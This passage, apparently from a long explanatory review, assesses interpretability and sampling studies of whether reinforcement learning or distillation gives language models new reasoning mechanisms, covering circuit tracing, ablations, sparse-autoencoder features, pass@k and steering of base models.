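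In the same paper, the circuit also varied with the prompt. The distilled 7B model's circuit became more complex when traced without the marker that opens its reasoning. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. With thinking off, its circuit contained many additional heads, and no heads appeared only with thinking on. The weights are the same in both modes, so changing the prompt can make heads look emergent without any training. The lack of heads specific to thinking mode also suggests that long reasoning doesn't require them, at least in this model.

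The beginning of a reasoning model's answer may be an especially poor place to look for reasoning. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that more than 95 percent of DeepSeek-R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Steering failed from the first token and worked only when the researchers applied it after a phrase like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". They suspect that R1 treats this phrase as part of the prompt. If the distilled models learned the same habit from R1's traces, some of the emergent heads may only help produce a stock phrase.

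A fairer comparison would use the same pair of texts for both models and trace each model's circuit twice, with each text serving once as the clean one. Heads that still appeared only in the reasoning model would be much better candidates for new components.

### What the ablations show

Park and colleagues tested whether the emergent heads matter by setting the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero and measuring accuracy. They did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from circuits for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The table gives accuracy percentages on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier contest.

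| Model and test | No ablation | Emergent heads removed | Original model's heads removed | TriviaQA heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled 1.5B, AIME | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 1.5B, AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 7B, AIME | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Distilled 7B, AMC | 81.9 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AIME | 13.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 0.05 |
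| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AMC | 38.5 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME | 13.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AMC | 32.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 |

The paper cites the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 in the distilled 1.5B model as evidence that the emergent heads support reasoning. With 30 problems, this is a difference of one problem. In the distilled 7B model, removing the emergent heads *raised* the score by four problems. If a model's true accuracy is 30 percent, the standard error on a test of this size is

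√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or about two and a half problems. Scores for the same model also vary between teams. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured the intact distilled 7B model at 46.7 percent on AIME 2024, two problems above the score in the table.

The best result for the emergent heads is on AIME 2025, where removing them made the distilled 1.5B model solve three fewer problems and removing the original model's heads made it solve one fewer. But on AMC, the original model's heads mattered more. The paper also reports results on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, but the intact model scored only 18.6 percent, which is worse than guessing, so a further drop is weak evidence about reasoning.

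The results for Qwen2.5-Math are more useful for deciding whether the heads are new, because the emergent heads are by definition outside its circuit. If these heads did nothing useful in that model, removing them should not have affected its accuracy. In the 1.5B model, removing them lowered accuracy on both contests by nearly as much as removing the model's own heads. In the 7B model, it halved the AIME score. Park and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-Math depends more on its own heads, but the 1.5B results support this only narrowly, and the 7B AIME result contradicts it. These differences are as noisy as the others, so they cannot prove that the emergent heads already supported reasoning, but they do undermine the claim that the heads were negligible.

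The heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning had a far larger effect. Removing about ten of them reduced scores on AIME 2024, AMC and the MATH benchmark to 0.1 percent or less. The paper lists these results under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, next to that model's scores before fine-tuning. If the team removed the heads from that original model, its performance already depended on them before the training that supposedly produced them.

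Such a collapse may have little to do with reasoning, since removing the TriviaQA heads also ruined both 1.5B models. A head's output has an average part, which is much the same on every prompt, and a part that depends on the prompt. Later layers may rely on the average part, so setting the whole output to zero can disrupt almost anything the model does. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive. When Park and colleagues did this to five emergent heads in the distilled 1.5B model, accuracy on AMC fell from about 60 to about 50 percent, and it fell as much when they did it to five of the original model's heads. They therefore interpret their main ablations only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is completely switched off.

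They also adjusted the strength of heads that had emerged under GRPO, again in the original model. Halving their output lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 percent and raised the MATH score from 56 to 63 percent. Increasing their output by 30 percent also lowered the AIME score to 3.3 percent and raised the MATH score to 60.2 percent. If these heads simply contributed to solving AIME problems, we'd expect strengthening and weakening them to have opposite effects.

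### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues traced a circuit every 100 training steps. During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most then stayed in the circuit. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. The researchers describe GRPO as a search that tries out heads and keeps the useful ones. In their view, distillation and supervised fine-tuning build new pathways, while GRPO mostly re-optimizes existing ones.

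The experiment doesn't establish this contrast, though it is plausible. GRPO has no step that tests individual heads. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and a head whose score is close to the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit after a small change.

The text each model writes could also explain why GRPO produced fewer emergent heads than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write like DeepSeek-R1, so its answers begin quite differently from the original model's. In the paper's examples, solutions written after GRPO read much more like the original ones. This difference in text could put more new heads in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning even if both methods changed the network equally.

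Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times higher than the main GRPO run. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used an even lower rate and activated many more heads after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that because Llama was weaker at mathematics, GRPO had a wider range of skills to improve. This would fit the fine-tuning experiments on other tasks, in which circuits usually changed more when the starting model did badly.

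### Stronger and more varied signals after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changes connections throughout the network, rather than looking for individual heads. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after training with GRPO, DPO or an older reinforcement learning method, PPO (proximal policy optimization). They used only problems that both models in a pair had solved with answers of similar length. For each connection, they estimated how much removing it would change the probability of the text the model had written.

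They then calculated three figures from these estimates. *Activation intensity* is their average size. Entropy is higher when the sizes vary more, and kurtosis is higher when a few connections are extreme. The table shows results on GSM8K, using text up to half the average answer length.

| Model | Training | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
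| Mistral | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

In the remaining pair, a distilled Qwen model that received further GRPO training, intensity on GSM8K rose by about 8 and 15 percent at the two text lengths that fit in memory. Other models showed exceptions, mostly when the team analyzed only the first few percent of an answer. DPO reduced kurtosis but did not consistently raise the other two measures.

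Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. PPO and GRPO train on new outputs from the current model, which may make it use circuits that were inactive after supervised fine-tuning. DPO trains on pairs from a more fixed dataset, so the model explores less. On this account, reinforcement learning strengthens existing circuits or activates them more often, much as Park and colleagues concluded for GRPO.

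An average over all connections can't confirm this, because a modest increase could come from stronger old pathways, a few new ones, or a change in how confident the model is about its text, since the estimates depend on gradients of that confidence. Each node is a whole attention or feed-forward layer, so a single head's function could change without the change showing in the results.

To test whether the internal changes improve performance, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's attempts are. At a temperature of 0.6, activation intensity and entropy peaked higher in the middle of training, and accuracy ended at 51.2 percent. At 1.0, the internal changes were smaller and accuracy stalled at around 36.5 percent. The team considers this support for a causal link. But changing the temperature also changes the text the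 model trains on, which could affect accuracy and activation intensity separately. A better test would strengthen or weaken the connections directly.

### Sparse features of reasoning models

A sparse autoencoder is a feature dictionary for a single model. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training text was half ordinary conversations and half R1's reasoning.

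To select features related to reasoning, they made a list of ten words that were much more common in R1's reasoning than in standard solutions to the same problems. The list was meant to capture hesitation, reflection and exploration, as words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" do. They then ranked features by a measure they call ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share of activity near these words) × *H*^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

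Each share is the feature's fraction of the total activity of all features. *H* is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and close to 0 if it is active near only one. The researchers read examples for the top 200 features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Steering with these features sometimes improved accuracy. The model solved 53.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems without steering, and each of seven listed features raised this, four of them by one problem and the best by four. The best feature also slightly shortened the reasoning. On MATH-500, the paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2 percentage points and 20.5 percent longer reasoning, but these figures come from different features. The feature that raised accuracy most lengthened the reasoning by only about 5 percent, and the one that lengthened it most raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

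Steering shows that a feature can affect the distilled model, but it doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that sparse autoencoders favor words that accompany reasoning, such as "wait", because these words look much the same each time, while reasoning can take many forms.

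In a small example based on their model, a state contains a word cue of size 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total size of about 1, but it varies randomly over 100 directions, so its size along each is about 0.1. As in the crosscoder example, a sparsity penalty of λ reduces the size of each value by up to λ/2. With λ = 0.3, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.85 and keeps 72 percent of its squared size. Most of the 100 small values become zero, and together they keep only about 5 percent of their squared size. The dictionary then has a clear feature for the word and almost nothing for the rest of the reasoning.

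Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features in each dictionary that best separated reasoning from other text. Inserting a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90 percent of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met the team's criteria for representing reasoning itself, and steering hardly changed benchmark scores.

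The criteria are strict, since a feature that detects "wait" could still help a model reconsider its answer. The candidates were also selected by a different method than ReasonScore, so the result is not direct evidence against the 46 features. But ReasonScore selects features that are active near particular words, so it is vulnerable to the same problem. If some of the 46 features mainly detect such words, a base model probably has similar ones, because "perhaps" and "however" are common in ordinary text.

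*Resa* (2025) counts reasoning features, which it defines as features that respond to no part of the prompt except the two markers around the model's reasoning. More of these features did not always mean better performance. Base models have little or no experience with such markers, so this kind of search would tend to find features specific to reasoning models whether or not their function is new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses sparse features to study how easy and hard problems reinforce or suppress reasoning features during reinforcement learning.

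Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and found features for behaviors such as backtracking. Steering could make R1 answer a question sooner or divide when prompted to multiply. With some features, stronger steering returned R1 to its original behavior before its text became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen this in other models and suggests that R1 detects the disturbance and corrects for it, but had not studied the effect systematically.

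### Which claims had a base-model test

Goodfire doesn't describe a dictionary for R1's base model, so its results can't show which features reasoning training added. Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Park and colleagues used the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math as baselines for the emergent heads. A head outside an instruct model's circuit may have been active in the base model's circuit, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not have shown that the head was new.

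In a supplementary analysis, Park and colleagues compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its distilled version. They used separate feature dictionaries for the two models and couldn't match individual features, so they added up the importance of each layer's components instead. Attention in the first layer and features in the middle and later layers became more important. This shows a shift in importance between parts of the network that both models have. It doesn't identify a part that the base model lacked.

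Galichin and colleagues make the most direct claim that features are absent before reasoning training, reporting that theirs exist only in reasoning models. They base this on the stage-wise technique that Bricken and colleagues used on the sleeper agents. The technique does compare the reasoning model with the base model, but that isn't enough to show that a feature is new. As with crosscoders, an existing feature can look new, here because the dictionary also adapts to new text. A feature missing from the base model's dictionary may still exist in the model's activations. There is reason to suspect this of some of these features, because a direction for backtracking has been derived from a base model.

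A fairer test would measure how strongly each of the 46 directions appears in the base model's states on the same reasoning text, then steer the base model with those directions. If the base model then hesitated or reconsidered in sensible places, reasoning training may not have created that response.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine pairs of base and reasoning models, including four whose reasoning versions came from reinforcement learning and four from distillation. For each reasoning behavior, it looks for a vector that can induce the behavior in the base model, and separately trains a classifier to determine when to apply the vector. It concludes that reasoning training mainly teaches models when to use mechanisms they already have. If so, reinforcement learning and distillation both change when mechanisms are triggered more than they create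 new ones.

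## Sampling and steering tests for reasoning ability in the base model

If a base model can already reason, it should solve some hard problems when given enough attempts, and the right change to its activations should make it reason more often. Researchers have tested the first prediction by sampling many answers and the second by steering the activations. Sampling requires no change to the model, but it provides evidence only from the model's answers. Steering tests the mechanism more directly, but researchers usually have to derive the change from a reasoning model or from text that model wrote.

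### What pass@k measures

For a single problem, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its pass@1 is 0.1 percent, but its pass@1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50 percent, pass@1,000 rises to almost 100 percent. The trained model's pass@1 is then 500 times the base model's, but its pass@1,000 is less than twice as high.

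Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 1,000, for example, the estimate of pass@100 is 19 percent. A benchmark score is the average over all problems. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for each problem is simply 1 if the model got anything right and 0 otherwise, so it depends heavily on luck.

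Random guessing can also produce a high pass@k. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is correct 0.1 percent of the time, but at least one of 1,000 independent guesses is correct 63 percent of the time (pass@1,000).

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other developers had trained directly from them. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each.

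The team also followed its own GRPO training run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

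The test set had 821 new problems, so the drop in the last column is a net loss of about 43 problems.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also compared an instruct model with its trained version on a sample of coding problems. The instruct model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the instruct model did not solve. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models.

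The reasoning behind the rarest successes was checked to rule out guessing. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 and the trained model for 23. On AIME problems with hard-to-guess answers, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6.

A solution can contain errors and still reach the right answer, which makes its soundness hard to judge. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct examples concerns 900 residents and the things they own. The model sets up a valid equation, but gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding four numbers, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. Still, the method is valid, and the model, which has had no reasoning training, twice notices an impossible result and starts again before finding this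 method.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, introduces new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

One reply is that the reinforcement learning in these comparisons was too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

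Another reply is that a benchmark average hides gains on some problems when losses on others offset them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The model learned to solve a meaningful share of the problems that it had not solved in 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Updating the model only on problems that it had failed in all eight sampled attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updating it only on problems it often solved could lower pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report the final score along with how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not.

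Coverage doesn't always shrink during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. The paper interprets the rise in pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but a rise in coverage can't prove that, and this one amounts to three of the 128 problems. The paper also didn't test the base model, because its earliest checkpoint had already gone through 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

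Their internal measurements are more useful. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained probes to detect them. For one kind of error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, and it was just as stable for the other kinds. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones was near chance on the reasoning steps but reached 0.93 at the final answer. This stage of training seems to have changed how the model produces its answer more than how it represents mistakes.

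The base model can already solve many of the problems that a short reinforcement learning run appears to teach it, if it gets a few more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always picked the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled normally, the base model was right on 23.5 percent of first attempts and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

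The 2026 results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning *never* extends what a model can solve. They still support the narrower claim that ordinary runs mostly make a model more likely to solve problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training could eventually surpass the base model.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

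It is hard to know what a pretrained model has seen, so some researchers use invented skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform a string of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not infer from the names what they did. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that nest one function inside another, and tested it on functions it had never combined during that training.

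Training on pairs of functions raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5 to about 30 percent, and on four from 1 to 15 percent. Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent but left accuracy on three nested functions near zero. If that model had combined functions reliably, we'd expect its accuracy on three to be about 0.9³, or 73 percent. Better knowledge of the individual functions therefore can't explain the gains from training on pairs.

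The training method also mattered. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts, scored only 15 percent on pairs and at most 2.6 percent on sets of three, while reinforcement learning on the same problems scored 64 and 27 percent.

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills partly because they used problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts, which left little reason to learn anything else. In their tests, reinforcement learning greatly improved pass@k on hard combinations for which the starting model's pass@k was near zero.

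Other experiments also indicate that the training problems need to make the model combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained a Qwen model on separate mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on combined problems improved accuracy on unseen combinations by 37.8 points, compared with 10 points for training on the separate parts.

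*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its model had already learned the separate operations, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five helped only if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Starting difficulty may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while chains of three or more may have been too hard to produce any correct answers to reward.

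Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the string experiment. Nested functions are common in computer code, so a pretrained model may already be able to combine functions, and further training may only encourage it to do so. To rule this out, they pretrained a small transformer from scratch on invented rewriting rules. If *ae* can become *c*, and *bc* can become *a*, the model can reduce *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. The pretraining data contained only single steps like these, never the shortcut from *bae* straight to *a*.

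Reinforcement learning rewarded the right final symbol without checking the steps. A model could not solve the harder problems one step at a time within the 256-token limit, so it had to use shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every valid rule, so they could check each step. They found that valid shortcuts had become more common than single steps about 12,500 iterations into training.

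Rejection fine-tuning learned fewer valid shortcuts because it copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose an invalid step appears in 2 of 4 successful attempts (50 percent) and 9 of 12 failed ones (75 percent). Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the step, but GRPO would make it less likely because it is more common among the failures.

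Shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They emerged reliably only when the pretraining data contained sustained chains of reductions. Data with equally frequent reductions scattered among other steps did not have the same effect.

In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it further with GRPO. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that no training problem had required on 7 of 9 circuits.

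These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps in ways it practically never did before. But the problems were unsolvable partly because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time. And since the researchers examined only what the models wrote, we don't know whether training connected existing circuits or built a new one for each shortcut.

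### Why pass@k cannot identify a mechanism

Two models can have the same pass@k and still solve problems in different ways. If reinforcement learning built a new circuit that compares several possible answers and picks the best one, pass@1 would rise sharply. Pass@1,000 might not change, because the base model already passes if any one of its 1,000 answers is correct, without having to choose between them. Sampling many times would therefore miss this kind of mechanism, which reasoning training might be expected to add.

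In the study of 29 grade-school problems, ablating a small set of features greatly reduced mathematical accuracy. Adding these features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, even though the base model could solve all 29 problems with repeated sampling.

A gap in pass@k does not prove that a mechanism is new either. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million (0.3^10). The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then less than 1 percent. If training raises each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem on 35 percent of first attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats this kind of improvement as a new capability because the base model almost never completed the whole path, but training could simply have strengthened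 the circuits the model already used for each step.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a proof that reinforcement learning makes no progress if the model never produces a correct answer. This relates to the argument that reinforcement learning cannot teach anything new, but the proof applies only to each problem at each moment. A model can learn from easier problems first, which may make its first success on a harder one likely enough to reward. A model that fails 1,000 times may also still have a small chance of success, because those failures only limit how high its success rate can be.

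### A backtracking direction from the base model

Steering can test one part of reasoning at a time. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. It compares the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. The researchers then ran these texts through each model and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32. As in the refusal studies, each model's direction is a difference of averages, in this case the average activation 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking (usually at the start of the preceding sentence) minus the overall average. Directions from these positions worked better than those from the backtracking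 itself.

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above that of two random directions. Some similarity was expected, though, because both directions came from the same text and the two models share most of their pretraining.

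The base model's direction does not work simply by promoting the word "wait". When Ward and colleagues translated the direction directly into output words, it did not noticeably favor "wait" or "but". It also had a much stronger effect than several control vectors, including random noise and directions for other parts of a solution. Noise alone did make the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often.

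The best interpretation is recombination, in which training puts an existing representation to a new use. The base model already computes the direction when it processes reasoning, but only the distilled model uses it to backtrack. Since the researchers added the direction at layer 10, the difference in response must come from the later layers or from other signals they receive. The part that responds to the direction could still be newly built, because the experiment shows only that the direction existed before distillation.

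It isn't clear what the direction represents. It is present in many contexts, including passages with no backtracking, and is sometimes absent when the model does backtrack. Steering with it at low strength also had little effect. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

The negative result for the base model is less certain than the positive one for the distilled model. The team measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". When the Qwen base model that solved the problem about the 900 residents started again, it used neither word. It wrote "Let's re-evaluate the problem" and "Let's try a different approach", which this measure would miss. A steered Llama base model might have reconsidered in similar words. The study also covers only one pair of models, so it shows that such reuse can happen but not how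 common it is.

### Steering a base model through a whole solution

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, tests how close steering can bring a base model to a reasoning model's performance. For each pair of base and reasoning models, the team sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They trained one steering vector per category to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token.

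To solve a new problem, the two models run side by side. When they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category of reasoning is under way, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model, which then writes the token. The researchers report the share of the gap that this closes:

recovered share = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

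The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark and the recovered share averaged over three mathematics tests, all in percent. QwQ-32B had both supervised training on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
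| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20 |
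| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20 |

The average for reinforcement learning is 76 percent. The paper gives 11 percent for distillation, which matches the average of the last five rows, but the four distilled models alone average about 8 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. The claim in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to reinforcement learning.

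However, the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which reads every token, signals each point where the base model is about to write something different, and selects the kind of reasoning to use. A small network trained on the reasoning model's text sets the strength of each push. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the disagreement marks where a change is needed, so the controller may supply some error detection as well as timing.

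In control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement learning pairs, knowing where the models disagree was not enough to match the full method, which recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two of the tests. Steering at the same positions with a randomly chosen category recovered 20 to 28 percent, and steering with random vectors made the base model worse. Steering at random positions recovered 28 percent in the larger model and nothing in the smaller one.

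A stricter test would replace the reasoning model with a classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If the hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the base model would contain both the ability to carry out each kind of reasoning and the information about when to use it. Tests should also separate reasoning from formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training runs to formatting, and steering could recover that part without improving the reasoning.

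The contrast between the two kinds of training is clearest at 32 billion parameters, where ORZ and the distilled model started from the same base model and reached similar accuracy. But some of the contrast may come from the writing style that a distilled model learns to imitate, as with the emergent attention heads in *Thinking Sparks!*. Imitating that style could leave more for the few vectors to correct. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may partly reflect the limits of their vectors.

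Ward and colleagues studied the same distilled Llama model that appears in the table. Steering its base model recovered none of the accuracy gap and, in the earlier experiment, did not produce backtracking. Yet that base model already contained a direction that triggers backtracking in the distilled model. The recovered share can therefore be near zero even when the base model already has important parts of a mechanism but does not yet connect them to its behavior.
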